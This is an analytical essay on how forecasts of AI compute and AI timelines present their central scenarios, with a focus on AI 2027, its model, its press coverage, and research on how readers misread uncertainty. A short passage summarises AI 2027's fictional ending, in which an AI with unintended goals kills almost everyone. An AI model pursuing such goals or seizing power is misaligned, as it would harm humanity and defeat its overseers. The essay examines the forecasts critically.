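In the forecast, growth in total capacity slows from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because chipmakers cannot get enough of the lithography machines that make advanced chips. If growth stayed at 2.2-fold, capacity would reach about 1,500 GW by 2031. The authors estimate that the world's lithography machines could produce chips for at most 780 to 870 GW by then, even if they made only AI chips. A continued trend therefore could not serve as the default for total capacity in this case.

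Some news reports singled out the American share. ARY News' *Europe’s viral doomsday scenario explained* says it is "only a matter of years" before America has 70% of the world's compute.

| Publication | Name of the central case | What stays constant | Claim about likelihood | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, model counts | Median scenario | Growth rates, with investment lowered after the power check | A "prediction", without a probability | Over 200 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 |
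| Epoch AI, AI in 2030 | Baseline | Growth rates | Likely | 1,000 times the compute |
| McKinsey | The scenario "we use in this article" | No single trend or policy | No probability | $7 trillion, including data centres for other work |
| DSIT | Main or medium scenario | Existing trends, for the most part | McKinsey expects medium demand | 13.6 GW, from the high scenario |
| Europe 2031 | Default scenario | European policy | An estimate, in support of a story that is not a prediction | 70% of compute in the United States |

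The central cases also give very different totals for AI data centres worldwide in 2030. Epoch AI's study of model counts put the total at about 100 GW, and McKinsey's middle scenario puts it at 156 GW. Europe 2031's growth rate for the following year implies roughly 300 GW. The AI Futures Project's forecast of April 2025, the starting point for Europe 2031, had 435 GW. Some of the difference may come from definitions, but a transformer manufacturer could still justify very different production plans by choosing a different central scenario.

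### Is a continued trend a neutral default?

In its report on AI in 2030, Epoch AI advises forecasters to look at how a quantity has grown recently, investigate why, and assume that growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason it cannot. Extrapolating a trend this way seems to require no opinion about the future. Anyone with the same data can repeat the calculation, and a forecaster who wants a different answer has to explain why.

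A constant growth rate is a much stronger assumption than constant behaviour. If developers spent the same amount on their largest cluster every year, training compute would still grow by about 47% a year (1.3 × 1.13 = 1.47), given the improvements in chips and the longer runs that Epoch AI assumes. For compute to grow 4.6-fold a year, developers also have to triple their spending every year. Both scenarios could be called "nothing changes", yet after five years the largest run would be about 300 times bigger in the second than in the first.

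The $200 billion cluster projected for 2030 would cost close to 1% of the United States' present annual output. Epoch AI argues that AI companies could justify such investments if their revenue kept tripling each year. It also argues that more compute will make AI more capable, attracting investment that will pay for still more compute. But if one very expensive model disappointed investors, developers would have less money for the next one, which would then be more likely to disappoint.

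Chips are another constraint, because the supply of computing power grows more slowly than the compute used in the largest training run. Epoch AI expects the total power of installed AI chips to grow 2.3-fold a year. In 2025, a leading training run used about 2.5% of it while operating. If training compute grew a thousandfold in five years and runs became 13% longer each year, the largest run of 2030 would need about 21% of all installed AI computing power. If training compute grew fivefold a year instead, that run would need about two-thirds. One developer might manage a run that used 21%, but several couldn't do so at once and still serve their customers. The two trends can continue together for a few years but not indefinitely.

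A forecast of the electricity needed for AI training can depend on which trend the forecaster continues. The power needed for the largest training run has grown about 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI calculated that it could grow as much as 2.9-fold a year if training compute stays on trend, because developers can't keep making runs longer at the old rate and would need more chips instead. Over five years, the gap between these rates compounds to a factor of four, which matches the published range of 4 to 16 GW for 2030. The low end continues the past growth of power, and the high end continues the past growth of compute. Epoch AI didn't model in detail whether anyone could supply that much electricity, and acknowledged that it may not be feasible.

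Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Developers could compensate by adding chips faster, but the compute trend would then continue only because the chip trend had changed.

Growth may continue despite constraints of this kind. The earlier study of power, chips, data and latency concluded that fourfold growth a year was feasible until 2030. But a forecaster who labels the continued trend "default" still assumes that investors, power companies and chip factories will all do far more than they do now. Labels such as "if spending keeps tripling" would make such assumptions clear.

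### How past extrapolations have done

The best defence of trend extrapolation is that it has often worked when people expected growth to end. In late 2024, journalists declared that scaling was dead. Grok-3 came out a few months later, trained with about 22 times the compute of GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's estimates. A forecaster who started from GPT-4 in March 2023 and assumed growth of 4.6-fold a year would have predicted a training run of about 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for February 2025, about 15% below the estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok-3.

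Epoch AI also tested the method on older data. Epoch AI used only information up to 2022 to predict how many new models would exceed each of four high thresholds in 2024, and was off by an average of 5 models. With only information up to 2019, before GPT-3 existed, the average error was 8.5 models. It describes these results as some assurance that the projection for 2030 is "in the right ballpark".

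The test is less demanding than the projection. The researchers extrapolated training compute directly, without predicting investment, so they tested only part of the method, and only for one year, 2024. An average miss of 5 models could be small or large depending on the threshold, since in most years very few models come close to the largest run.

Other extrapolations would have failed badly. DSIT cites an OpenAI analysis which found that the compute required for AI doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, or grew about 11.5-fold a year. Extending that trend for six years would have predicted growth by a factor of more than two million. Compute actually grew 4.6-fold a year, or by a factor of about 9,500, so the forecast would have been about 250 times too high. Fitting the trend to a longer period would have reduced the error, but in 2018 the fast trend was the newer evidence.

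Judgement also appears to have done better than the simple trend so far in the period since Grok-3. You's estimate of 2027 for a 10²⁷ pretraining run accounted for how many chips OpenAI had and what else it needed them for. The simple trend put the same milestone in 2025. If a developer has secretly completed such a run, the trend did better than it now appears.

None of this systematically tests whether trends or expert judgement predict training compute more accurately. Researchers would need to collect dated expert forecasts and compare their errors with those of trends fitted on the same dates. Epoch AI's 13 staff forecasts for 2028 could contribute a little, but their average was so close to the trend that comparing the two may not show which was better.

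## Modes, medians and default settings in forecasts of AI capability

Readers can misread central scenarios for AI's abilities in the same ways they misread those for compute, and AI 2027 is the best-known case. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company. In early 2027, OpenBrain's AI is close to doing all of the company's coding. The AI speeds up research on its successors, and by the end of the year OpenBrain has AI that is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In the one the authors thought more likely, America and China keep racing and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, and its AI ends up with the goals its developers intended.

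When AI 2027 was published, none of its authors had a median as early as 2027, though many readers thought they expected the events it describes by that year.

### How 2027 became the year

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI employee, had a median of 2027 for AGI when he and Eli Lifland started the first draft in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Lifland's median was 2038 when they started and 2031 when they published, according to the AI Futures Project's history of their forecasts. The story's date of 2027 was therefore about a year earlier than Kokotajlo's median at publication and about four years earlier than Lifland's.

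In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. The compute figures were easy to adjust, but the order and speed of events were not. Results from the project's later model suggest why the story would have had to change with the date. In 35% of the simulations that fully automate coding in 2027, AI then improves itself faster than the AI 2027 forecast assumed, compared with about 17% of all simulations. A later date would therefore tend to mean slower self-improvement, giving governments more time to react. Kokotajlo doubts this correlation because companies would have far more compute if the process started later.

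The story was also meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, not a compromise. Lifland thought giving one person the final say was better than writing by committee. He later said it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between his median and Kokotajlo's.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, disclosed the mismatch at launch. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", he writes that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's "modal prediction (and because it would be annoying to change)". He suggests readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning about a one in five chance that events would move that fast or faster.

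A milestone can have only a 20% chance of arriving by its most likely year. In the earlier example of a milestone with a median of four years, the chance of arrival by the most likely date was 21%. A reader who knows only that 2027 was "the most likely year" would probably not guess that the forecasters saw an 80% chance of a later arrival.

### Building a story from likely events

On the biggest questions, such as timing, government involvement and whether AI would share human goals, the authors tried to write what they thought most likely, but they also had to fill in details they knew were improbable. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI develops in the story. Five independent details with a 20% chance each would all come true in about one case in 3,000.

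A scenario that follows the most likely event at every step can leave out something that will probably happen. Lifland's example, quoted on AXRP, is an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who always chooses the most likely outcome will never include it, yet there is a 63% chance that it happens at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 (1 − 0.97³³). The uneventful story is the mode because it is more likely than any single story in which the event happens in a particular month, but it will probably be wrong. Lifland thinks AI 2027 should probably have included more strange events, although critics could then have attacked each one as far-fetched.

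AI 2027 has two endings, partly because its authors worried that a single one would make them look too certain. Having two may have helped readers see that the outcome was open, but it could not show them that the dates were open too, because both endings share the same timeline until late 2027.

### Three statistics for one milestone

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project listed the most likely year, the median arrival date, and the date from a model run using median inputs for its old and new forecasts. These dates differed widely for the "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the work of a team 30 times the size of a leading AI company's programming staff, with each member as good as the company's best programmer and 30 times as fast. The values below are from April 2025, and all but those in the top row are Lifland's.

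| Statistic | Date of a superhuman coder |
|---|---|
| Most likely year (approximate) | 2027 |
| Model run with median inputs | January 2027 or September 2028 |
| Median of the model's output | December 2028 |
| Lifland's own median, after adjusting for the model's flaws | 2030 |

The top row is approximate because the team members called 2027 one of the most likely years for AI's whole takeoff, not for this milestone alone.

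The median-input run has two dates because the model had two main versions of how time horizons grow. In one, they double at a steady rate unless AI speeds up research. In the other, each doubling takes less time than the one before (superexponential growth). Lifland gave each version a 45% chance and slower growth the remaining 10%. When the three are ordered by speed, steady growth is narrowly the median. If he had moved six percentage points from steady to superexponential growth, the median-input date would have been 20 months earlier, in January 2027 instead of September 2028. The median of all the simulations would have moved much less.

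Default settings in the newer model matter at least as much. With Kokotajlo's inputs from December 2025, changing superexponential growth to steady growth moved the forecast date for full coding automation from 2029 to 2034. Also assuming that time horizons double every four months, as they recently had, brought the date back to 2030. A visitor to the model's website could get any of these dates by changing one or two inputs.

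The time between two milestones can also be misleading. Lifland's median for full coding automation was about three years earlier than his median for AGI, by which the team means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But his median for the time between them was only 1.25 years. Three equally likely futures show how this can happen:

- Coding automation comes in 2028 and AGI in 2029.
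- Coding automation comes in 2032 and AGI in 2042.
- Coding automation comes in 2034 and AGI in 2035.

The median dates, 2032 and 2035, are three years apart, but the median gap is one year. A government that saw only the two dates might plan for three years of warning and get only one.

### The press coverage

The AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025, with later dates than the old one. Several news outlets reported this as Kokotajlo changing his mind. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". *Inc* wrote that he had predicted the end of humanity in 2027, although *AI 2027* puts it in 2030, and in only one of its two endings.

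A month later, the AI Futures Project published a list of what it considered errors:

- *The Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that the authors had been confident about 2027.
- *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old most likely year with the new model's run on median inputs. *The Washington Post* also compared the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new medians.
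- The same four outlets took the result that the model's website showed by default for Kokotajlo's view. It used Lifland's inputs.

The next table shows how much each statistic really moved.

| Statistic | April 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely year of AGI | About 2027 | 2028 or 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 |
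| Median-input run for a superhuman coder, with Lifland's inputs | January 2027 or September 2028 | December 2031 |

Comparisons within a row are fair and show delays of between one and five years, but comparisons across rows can exaggerate the change. Someone who compared the 2027 in the top row with Lifland's new median of January 2035, and thought both were Kokotajlo's, would report a delay of more than seven years, when Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years.

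The AI Futures Project accepts part of the blame, because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year. It probably added to the confusion when it announced the model and wrote that improvements had shifted "our median for full coding automation" by roughly three to five years. That is the difference between the median-input runs in the bottom row. Lifland's own median moved from 2030 for a superhuman coder to 2032 for an "automated coder", a slightly easier milestone. A journalist who read the announcement carefully could still have overstated how much the forecasters had changed their minds.

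Whether the forecasts were getting later depends on the starting date. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021 and had moved 25 years earlier by January 2026. In November 2020, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030. His median for AGI in January 2026 was close to that date, so he had roughly returned to his 2020 view.

The authors wrote to each publication's contact address. In comments on a copy of the post, the AI Futures Project says that only one publication replied, denying that its article was wrong. This is the authors' account, and the outlets might describe the errors differently.

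### What changing the default fixed

The website's default results used Lifland's inputs. A label next to the results stated this, but journalists attributed them to Kokotajlo, which Lifland thinks is because Kokotajlo is better known. After the articles came out, the authors added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the foreword of AI 2027 and changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs. Changing the default instead of adding another label was sensible, since the existing label had not worked.

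The new default shows the right person's inputs, but a visitor who took the model's results for Lifland's own forecast would still be mistaken. Lifland's median for full coding automation was about a year and a half later than the model's. In January 2026, his median for AGI was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and of the wider economy. The model's two medians were about five and a half years apart, while Lifland's were about two and a half years apart.

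A later version of the website has a similar problem. The model now has three methods for estimating when AI will automate coding, and each author's overall forecast is a weighted mixture of them. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), visitors see the version based on one method unless they select another from a menu, so those who don't open the menu see only part of each author's forecast.

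### The dispute over the title

Critics of the title expect the public to treat the end of 2027 as a deadline. If the world still looks fairly normal then, they say, many people will conclude that the authors were wrong and ignore the rest of the story. One critic said the authors were sacrificing their future credibility for attention. Another suggested a date between 2028 and 2030, which would have been closer to the authors' medians and kept the story relevant for longer.

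The absence of AGI by the end of 2027 would be only weak evidence against Kokotajlo's forecast. In an interview recorded in early 2026, Lifland said that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by then. Suppose a sceptic gives it 1%. If AGI does not arrive, Kokotajlo will have given that outcome 80% and the sceptic 99%. A reader who started with equal trust in both should then favour the sceptic only slightly, by 55% to 45%. If AGI does arrive, the same reader should favour Kokotajlo by 20 to 1. If it does not, readers who know only the title *AI 2027* will probably judge him much more harshly than the 55% to 45% split warrants.

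Lifland thinks it is fine to publish the most likely year if it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about doing so. AI 2027 narrowly passes this test, but broader forecasts would fail it. If a distribution as wide as Toby Ord's, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years, were roughly lognormal, the chance of arrival by the most likely year would be only about 9%.

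Another defence is that AI 2027 works like a project plan. Someone might list the steps of a project and find that they take four months, but promise to finish in six because something usually goes wrong. The four-month list is more useful to a colleague who wants to check the steps, because it has no vague allowance for delays. Similarly, AI 2027 describes what happens if nothing unexpected slows AI down, so a critic can say exactly which step seems wrong.

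This is a good reason to write such a story, but it does not make the story's date a good central estimate. Suppose the four-month project has ten steps, each with an independent 20% chance of a one-month delay. The project would take six months on average, with an 11% chance of finishing in four. By Lifland's test, a plan with no delays would be too unlikely to publish as the main case.

Others argue that people should hear about serious dangers that could arrive soon, even if they probably won't. This argument resembles the engineers' case for keeping RCP8.5 as a pathway to prepare for, and it has the same weakness. The warning is useful only if the audience understands that the early date is possible but not the expected one.

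Kokotajlo came to agree that a title without a year would have been better. For a while he had argued for "What Superintelligence Looks Like", but in the team's survey it was only his third choice, after "What 2027 Looks Like" and "Crunchtime 2027". The web address proposed for that title still included 2027. One commenter replied that the title hardly matters, because if AI is obviously transforming the world by the end of 2027, few people will complain that the story was a little early, and if it isn't, "AI 2029" would not have looked much better.

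Lifland says the title made people focus on dates more than the team had expected. He is glad that many people learned AI could advance quickly, but disappointed that few wrote good alternative scenarios. Several scenarios with different dates would have shown the uncertainty better than a disclaimer.

The project's next scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, came out in 2026 and also has a year in its title. While the team was still writing it, Lifland described it as partly a recommendation, because in it the American government acts as the team hopes it will. He said AGI would arrive around 2030 by default. Readers who assume, from AI 2027, that the year in the title is the date of AGI would be wrong by about ten years.

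### How much the model supported the story

In mid-2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the timelines model behind AI 2027. Part of the critique was that the vivid story, technical appendices and sophisticated charts made the forecast look like the product of rigorous modelling, although many of the model's inputs were guesses.

Titotal's main example was the superexponential curve, in which the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon by that point, whether AI can do 15-minute tasks at the start or only tasks that take a fraction of a second. The assumed 10% largely determines the date, even though a chart of the curve looks like an extrapolation of measured data.

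Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that some such growth is plausible, since AI should eventually outperform humans at tasks of any length. They stood by their claim that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Their model, which they had updated by then, had medians of 2029 and 2030 but still put the chance of superhuman coders by 2027 at about 25% to 40%. They agreed that a graph they had shared on social media was not typical of the model's runs, promised to correct it, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. In July, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. He has since told AXRP that titotal made good points about the details but was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting.

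Lifland was reluctant to add a prominent disclaimer about the guesses because he feared general readers would then think the forecast useless. His worry is understandable, but readers cannot decide how much to trust a forecast if its authors withhold the reasons to doubt it.

The order of events also supports titotal's complaint about presentation. Kokotajlo's median was already 2027 in December 2022, long before METR published the time horizons that the model extrapolates. The team made the timelines forecast late in the project, and Lifland says it served mainly to explain their reasoning and had little effect on the story's dates. Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 largely because of this work, but the story stayed in 2027, and readers who thought the model had produced that year were mistaken.

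### Later, then earlier: the revisions of 2026

The forecasts shifted earlier again within three months. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their medians for AGI about a year and a half earlier.

The reasons were mostly new data. METR had revised its time horizons, and newly tested AI models had continued the fast trend since 2024. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80%-success time horizon he thought necessary for full coding automation from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That is 1.6 fewer doublings, so at four months each, this judgement alone would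 bring the date forward by about half a year.

Reports of the forecasts can easily become outdated. AXRP published its interview with Lifland in August 2026 but recorded it before the April update. In it, Lifland gives his and Kokotajlo's medians from January and warns that they may already be too late. By the time the interview was published, those medians were one or two revisions out of date.

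*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which followed later in the year, moved the dates only slightly earlier but changed what they meant. The authors had never settled whether they were forecasting what would happen or what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Their documentation implied they had allowed for slowdowns, while some of them had explicitly assumed none. They decided to make all their forecasts from then on "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible".

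This turns the forecast into a projection, because its condition may turn out to be false. Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, gives a 60% chance of full coding automation by January 2030 if the condition holds. If there were a 25% chance that regulation or voluntary pauses delayed automation beyond that date, the overall chance would be 45%, and his median would move from before January 2030 to after it. A journalist who left out the condition would then wrongly report that automation by that date was more likely than not.

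The condition also makes the forecasts harder to check. If the milestone comes late, the forecasters could attribute the delay to policy, and critics would have to show that the technology wasn't ready. Comparisons with older medians are also less reliable, since some of those may have included an allowance for slowdowns. But the conditional forecast is more useful to a government deciding whether to slow AI down, because the government needs to know what would happen if it didn't.

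The update also added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at those companies. Its authors prefer uplift because the level needed for full automation is less uncertain. In a simplified version, Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes engineers twice as fast, that the extra speed (uplift minus one) doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to an uplift of 20. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32, the full model's value, adds less than four months. With time horizons, Kokotajlo had wondered whether the required horizon was one month or a hundred years, which changes the forecast date by about 41 months even if the horizon doubles every four months.

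The starting point is less certain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. If the true figure were 1.04, the simple calculation would give 44 months instead of 21.

Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date from time horizons, revenue and uplift, and this made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three methods, and they share the same projections of compute and research staff. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views, although they tried not to look at the results first. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, as it is for other forecasts that share assumptions.

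### Grading reality against the story

AI 2027 is specific enough to check long before the story ends. The AI Futures Project compares measurements such as AI revenue and benchmark scores with the story's values and calculates how fast the world is moving relative to the story. In April 2026, it estimated that the world was moving at roughly 65% of the story's pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the figure at 70% to 90%, depending on which measurements were included and how they were combined.

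The authors calculate that progress at a steady 75% of the scenario's pace would bring full coding automation in mid-2027, and 60% would bring it in early 2028. These dates fit a scenario that places the milestone about 21 months after publication, since 21 ÷ 0.75 = 28 months and 21 ÷ 0.6 = 35 months. The range from 70% to 90% would then give dates between about March and October 2027. Kokotajlo gives this method little weight, and it brought his forecast forward by only one month.

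The story was faster than its authors' medians, so progress that exactly matched those medians would also have scored below 100%. A pace of 75% therefore does not necessarily mean that the prediction is failing. The table uses the date of human-level AI, which the story reaches in mid-2027, and treats a median given only as a year as the middle of that year.

| Forecast in April 2025 | Months from publication to human-level AI | Pace that would match it |
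|---|---|---|
| The story | 27 | 100% |
| Kokotajlo's median, 2028 | 39 | 69% |
| Lifland's median, 2031 | 75 | 36% |

By this measure, 70% to 90% is slightly to considerably faster than Kokotajlo's median as of April 2025 (69%) and about twice as fast as Lifland's (36%). Readers can compare the pace with 100% to judge whether AI is behind the story, or with these medians to judge whether the forecasters were too aggressive.

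The score also depends on what it counts. For the later assessment, the authors removed some outdated predictions for 2025 and began to estimate uplift separately for released and internal AI systems. Part of the apparent acceleration since April could therefore come from the change in method. Uplift lags well behind the other measures, partly because the authors now think it started lower than they had assumed. They also left out the Chinese company's compute budget because they lacked data.

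Some of the story's misses are hard to express as a pace, so a high average pace could hide errors in its politics. By mid-2026 in the story, China has merged its AI projects and prioritized acquiring compute, but the authors see no sign that this has happened. Their largest numerical error was in forecasting public attention to AI, which has not risen in the survey they chose, although they suspect that the survey is a poor measure.

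Converting the score into a date also requires assuming that the pace of progress relative to the story stays constant. In the story, improvement is mostly steady until the end of 2026, then becomes much faster in 2027, when AI begins to improve itself. The score so far could be 75% whether this feedback turns out to be weak or as strong as in the story. If it is weak, the pace relative to the story would drop sharply in 2027, and AGI could come years later than the score now implies.

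## How readers interpret central lines and scenario labels

Journalists attributed the AI Futures Project's default results to the wrong forecaster, although a label next to the results named the right one. Experiments with weather forecasts suggest that such errors are common, perhaps because people decide what a chart means before they read the text that explains it.

### Temperature brackets and hurricane cones

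In *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users*, Savelli and Joslyn (2013) showed people forecasts of daytime high and night-time low temperatures and asked them for the most likely value of each. Each forecast had a best estimate in the middle of a bracket marking a range with an 80% chance of containing the actual temperature. According to *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021), a review from the same laboratory, 36% of participants thought the bracket ran from the night's low to the day's high, even though a prominent key explained each number.

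Participants still made the error when shown dashed lines, blurred ends, a key inside the graphic or even a plain number with a plus-or-minus sign. The error nearly disappeared when text replaced the graphic, and 94% of participants read the text correctly. Forecasters who define a shaded band only in the legend should therefore expect some readers to misunderstand it.

People know that a single-value weather forecast can be wrong. In the same research, participants who saw only one temperature expected a wider range of outcomes than those who saw the 80% range. But they had years of experience with weather forecasts. Readers of a compute forecast for 2030 have no such experience, so if they see only a central line, they could guess a range that is much too wide or much too narrow.

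The "cone of uncertainty" on hurricane maps surrounds a storm's probable path and widens because forecasters are less sure about later positions. Many people think it shows the storm growing, and that the line in the middle is the storm's main path. Even some emergency managers have made this mistake. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* describes an experiment in which participants saw either the cone or a set of possible tracks and judged the storm's size and intensity at an oil rig. In this and similar experiments, people who saw the cone tended to expect a larger and more damaging storm.

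Separate tracks caused a milder problem. People expected more damage at a location if one of the tracks crossed it, although the researchers had placed the tracks at random. Drawing a few model runs over a shaded band could cause a similar error. A company whose plans match one of those runs might think that future more likely than the others.

One experiment tested climate maps on professionals in fields such as emergency management, agriculture and energy. The maps used colour to show whether temperatures would probably be above, near or below normal, and stronger colour for a higher probability. Almost half of the participants thought grey, which showed the probability of near-normal temperatures, simply meant "normal temperatures". Readers of an AI forecast might similarly take a "median scenario" to be the normal future and forget that it has a probability.

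### Probability words

A forecaster could describe a scenario as "likely" instead of drawing a range, but people interpret such words very differently. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the probability each sentence was meant to convey. Some participants saw only the words, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range next to each word.

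| Term | IPCC's definition | Median estimate without numbers in the sentence | Median estimate with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the terms appeared without numbers, the median estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" were the same. A quarter of participants put "very likely" below 70%. Adding numbers reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%. Some of the remaining errors may come from the wording of the sentences, because three of the six with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a double negative.

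The table of definitions helped much less. Participants also gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the authors could have meant. Only 19% of these ranges fully matched the definitions when participants could consult the table, compared with 13% when they could not. AI forecasters who define "median" or "default" in a methods section are using the same approach, which helped only a little here.

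*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found similar errors in 25 samples covering 24 countries and 17 languages. Fordham University reports that the vast majority of participants read "very likely" as a probability of around 70%. Adding numbers doubled the share of correct answers for the most extreme terms. Even with the numbers, only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the definitions, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma. Budescu told them that participants' own beliefs about the climate may have influenced their answers. Strong views about AI could similarly influence how people read a forecast of its progress.

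Readers also respond to how precise the numbers are. In the 2009 experiment, some participants saw narrower ranges than the IPCC's, such as an interval of five percentage points for "very likely". Their own ranges for that term averaged 11 points wide, compared with 23 for those who saw the full range. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let its authors use narrower ranges where the evidence allows. For AI forecasters, this effect is also a risk, because readers may believe a precise-looking "62%" even if it is a guess.

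Forecasters sometimes leave out numbers because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. Eli Lifland had a similar worry about adding a prominent disclaimer to the AI 2027 forecast. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* summarizes weather experiments in which people trusted forecasts with numerical probabilities more than single-value forecasts and made better decisions with them, whatever their level of education. A disclaimer that many inputs are guesses might still reduce trust, because it is a more damaging admission than a 30% chance of frost.

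### Detailed stories

Each detail a forecaster adds to a scenario can only lower its probability, because the original event and the detail must both happen. But a plausible detail can make the scenario seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on 115 professional forecasters at a 1982 conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The geometric means of the estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

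No forecaster in this experiment compared the two versions, so none contradicted themselves. The invasion probably gave people a reason for a break in relations that they would not otherwise have thought of. The month-by-month story in AI 2027 similarly gives a reason for each event, even for details its authors considered improbable.

Asking for counts instead of percentages reduced the error in another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. Participants estimated how many men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many had had one and were over 55. When asked for percentages, 65% of participants gave a higher figure for the combination. When asked how many of 100 men fit each description, 25% did. "In 30 of 100 runs" may therefore be safer than "with a probability of 30%", although this experiment did not involve forecasts.

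Adding a probability to a story helps some readers more than others. Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters (2009) gave people terrorist attack forecasts that combined a narrative with a probability. Participants who were good with numbers paid more attention to the probability, while the others relied more on the narrative. If this also applies to AI scenarios, readers who are less good with numbers will get less from a percentage at the top of a vivid story, even though they need it more.

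### How a label itself could be tested

None of these experiments used an AI forecast, and none showed different people the same line under different names, such as "business as usual", "reference" and "median". The claim that the label "business as usual" makes a line seem likely therefore rests on cases such as the misuse of RCP8.5, where the scenario's contents and publicity could also have misled readers.

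Researchers could test the effect of labels directly by showing separate groups the same chart of training compute with only the label changed. They should first ask what the line shows, because asking about probability first would reveal that the forecast is uncertain. If 36% of people misread one label and 20% another, about 120 people per label would give the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. To test whether people favour a middle option, they could show the same scenario as the second of three and as the second of four.

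### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England has several times changed how it presents its central forecast. It introduced fan charts for its economic forecasts in 1996, according to Continuum Economics' *BoE Forecast Report*. A fan chart shows a central path surrounded by shaded bands that widen over time. The Bank's central path was the mode, or most likely outcome, according to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*.

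When the risks are lopsided, the mode of a fan chart differs from the median. The Bank's method joined halves of two different bell curves at the mode. Suppose the most likely inflation rate is 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points for the lower half and 1.2 for the upper half. The chance that inflation exceeds 2% is 1.2 ÷ (0.8 + 1.2) = 60%, and the median is about 2.25%. A reader who took the central line at 2% for the median would underestimate the risk of high inflation.

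In 2024, Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting. He criticized its fan charts for "weak conceptual foundations" and wrote that the public paid them little attention. City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform* reports that he wanted the Bank to eliminate the charts, give less prominence to the central forecast and use more scenarios. The Bank accepted all twelve of his recommendations but had not dropped the charts by October 2025. In *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*, Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) wrote that the Bank would keep them "for now", with bands based on past forecast errors.

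Two other changes made the forecast less specific. The Bank now describes its central projection as one that most of its Monetary Policy Committee considers "a reasonable baseline". Unlike "most likely", this phrase does not identify a statistic. The committee also stopped adjusting the fan to show lopsided risks and began to describe them in words. In July 2026, for example, it judged that the risks to inflation were "tilted to the upside" relative to the central projection, according to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026). This could mean a 55% or an 80% chance of inflation above that projection. A number would have been better, because people interpret probability words so differently.

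The Bank went further in April 2026, when war in the Middle East made energy prices very hard to predict. It published three scenarios, A, B and C, without a central projection. In *Remaining Anchored*, the Bank's governor said that none of the three was the central case or had a probability attached (Bailey, 2026). He added that he did not expect this to become the norm.

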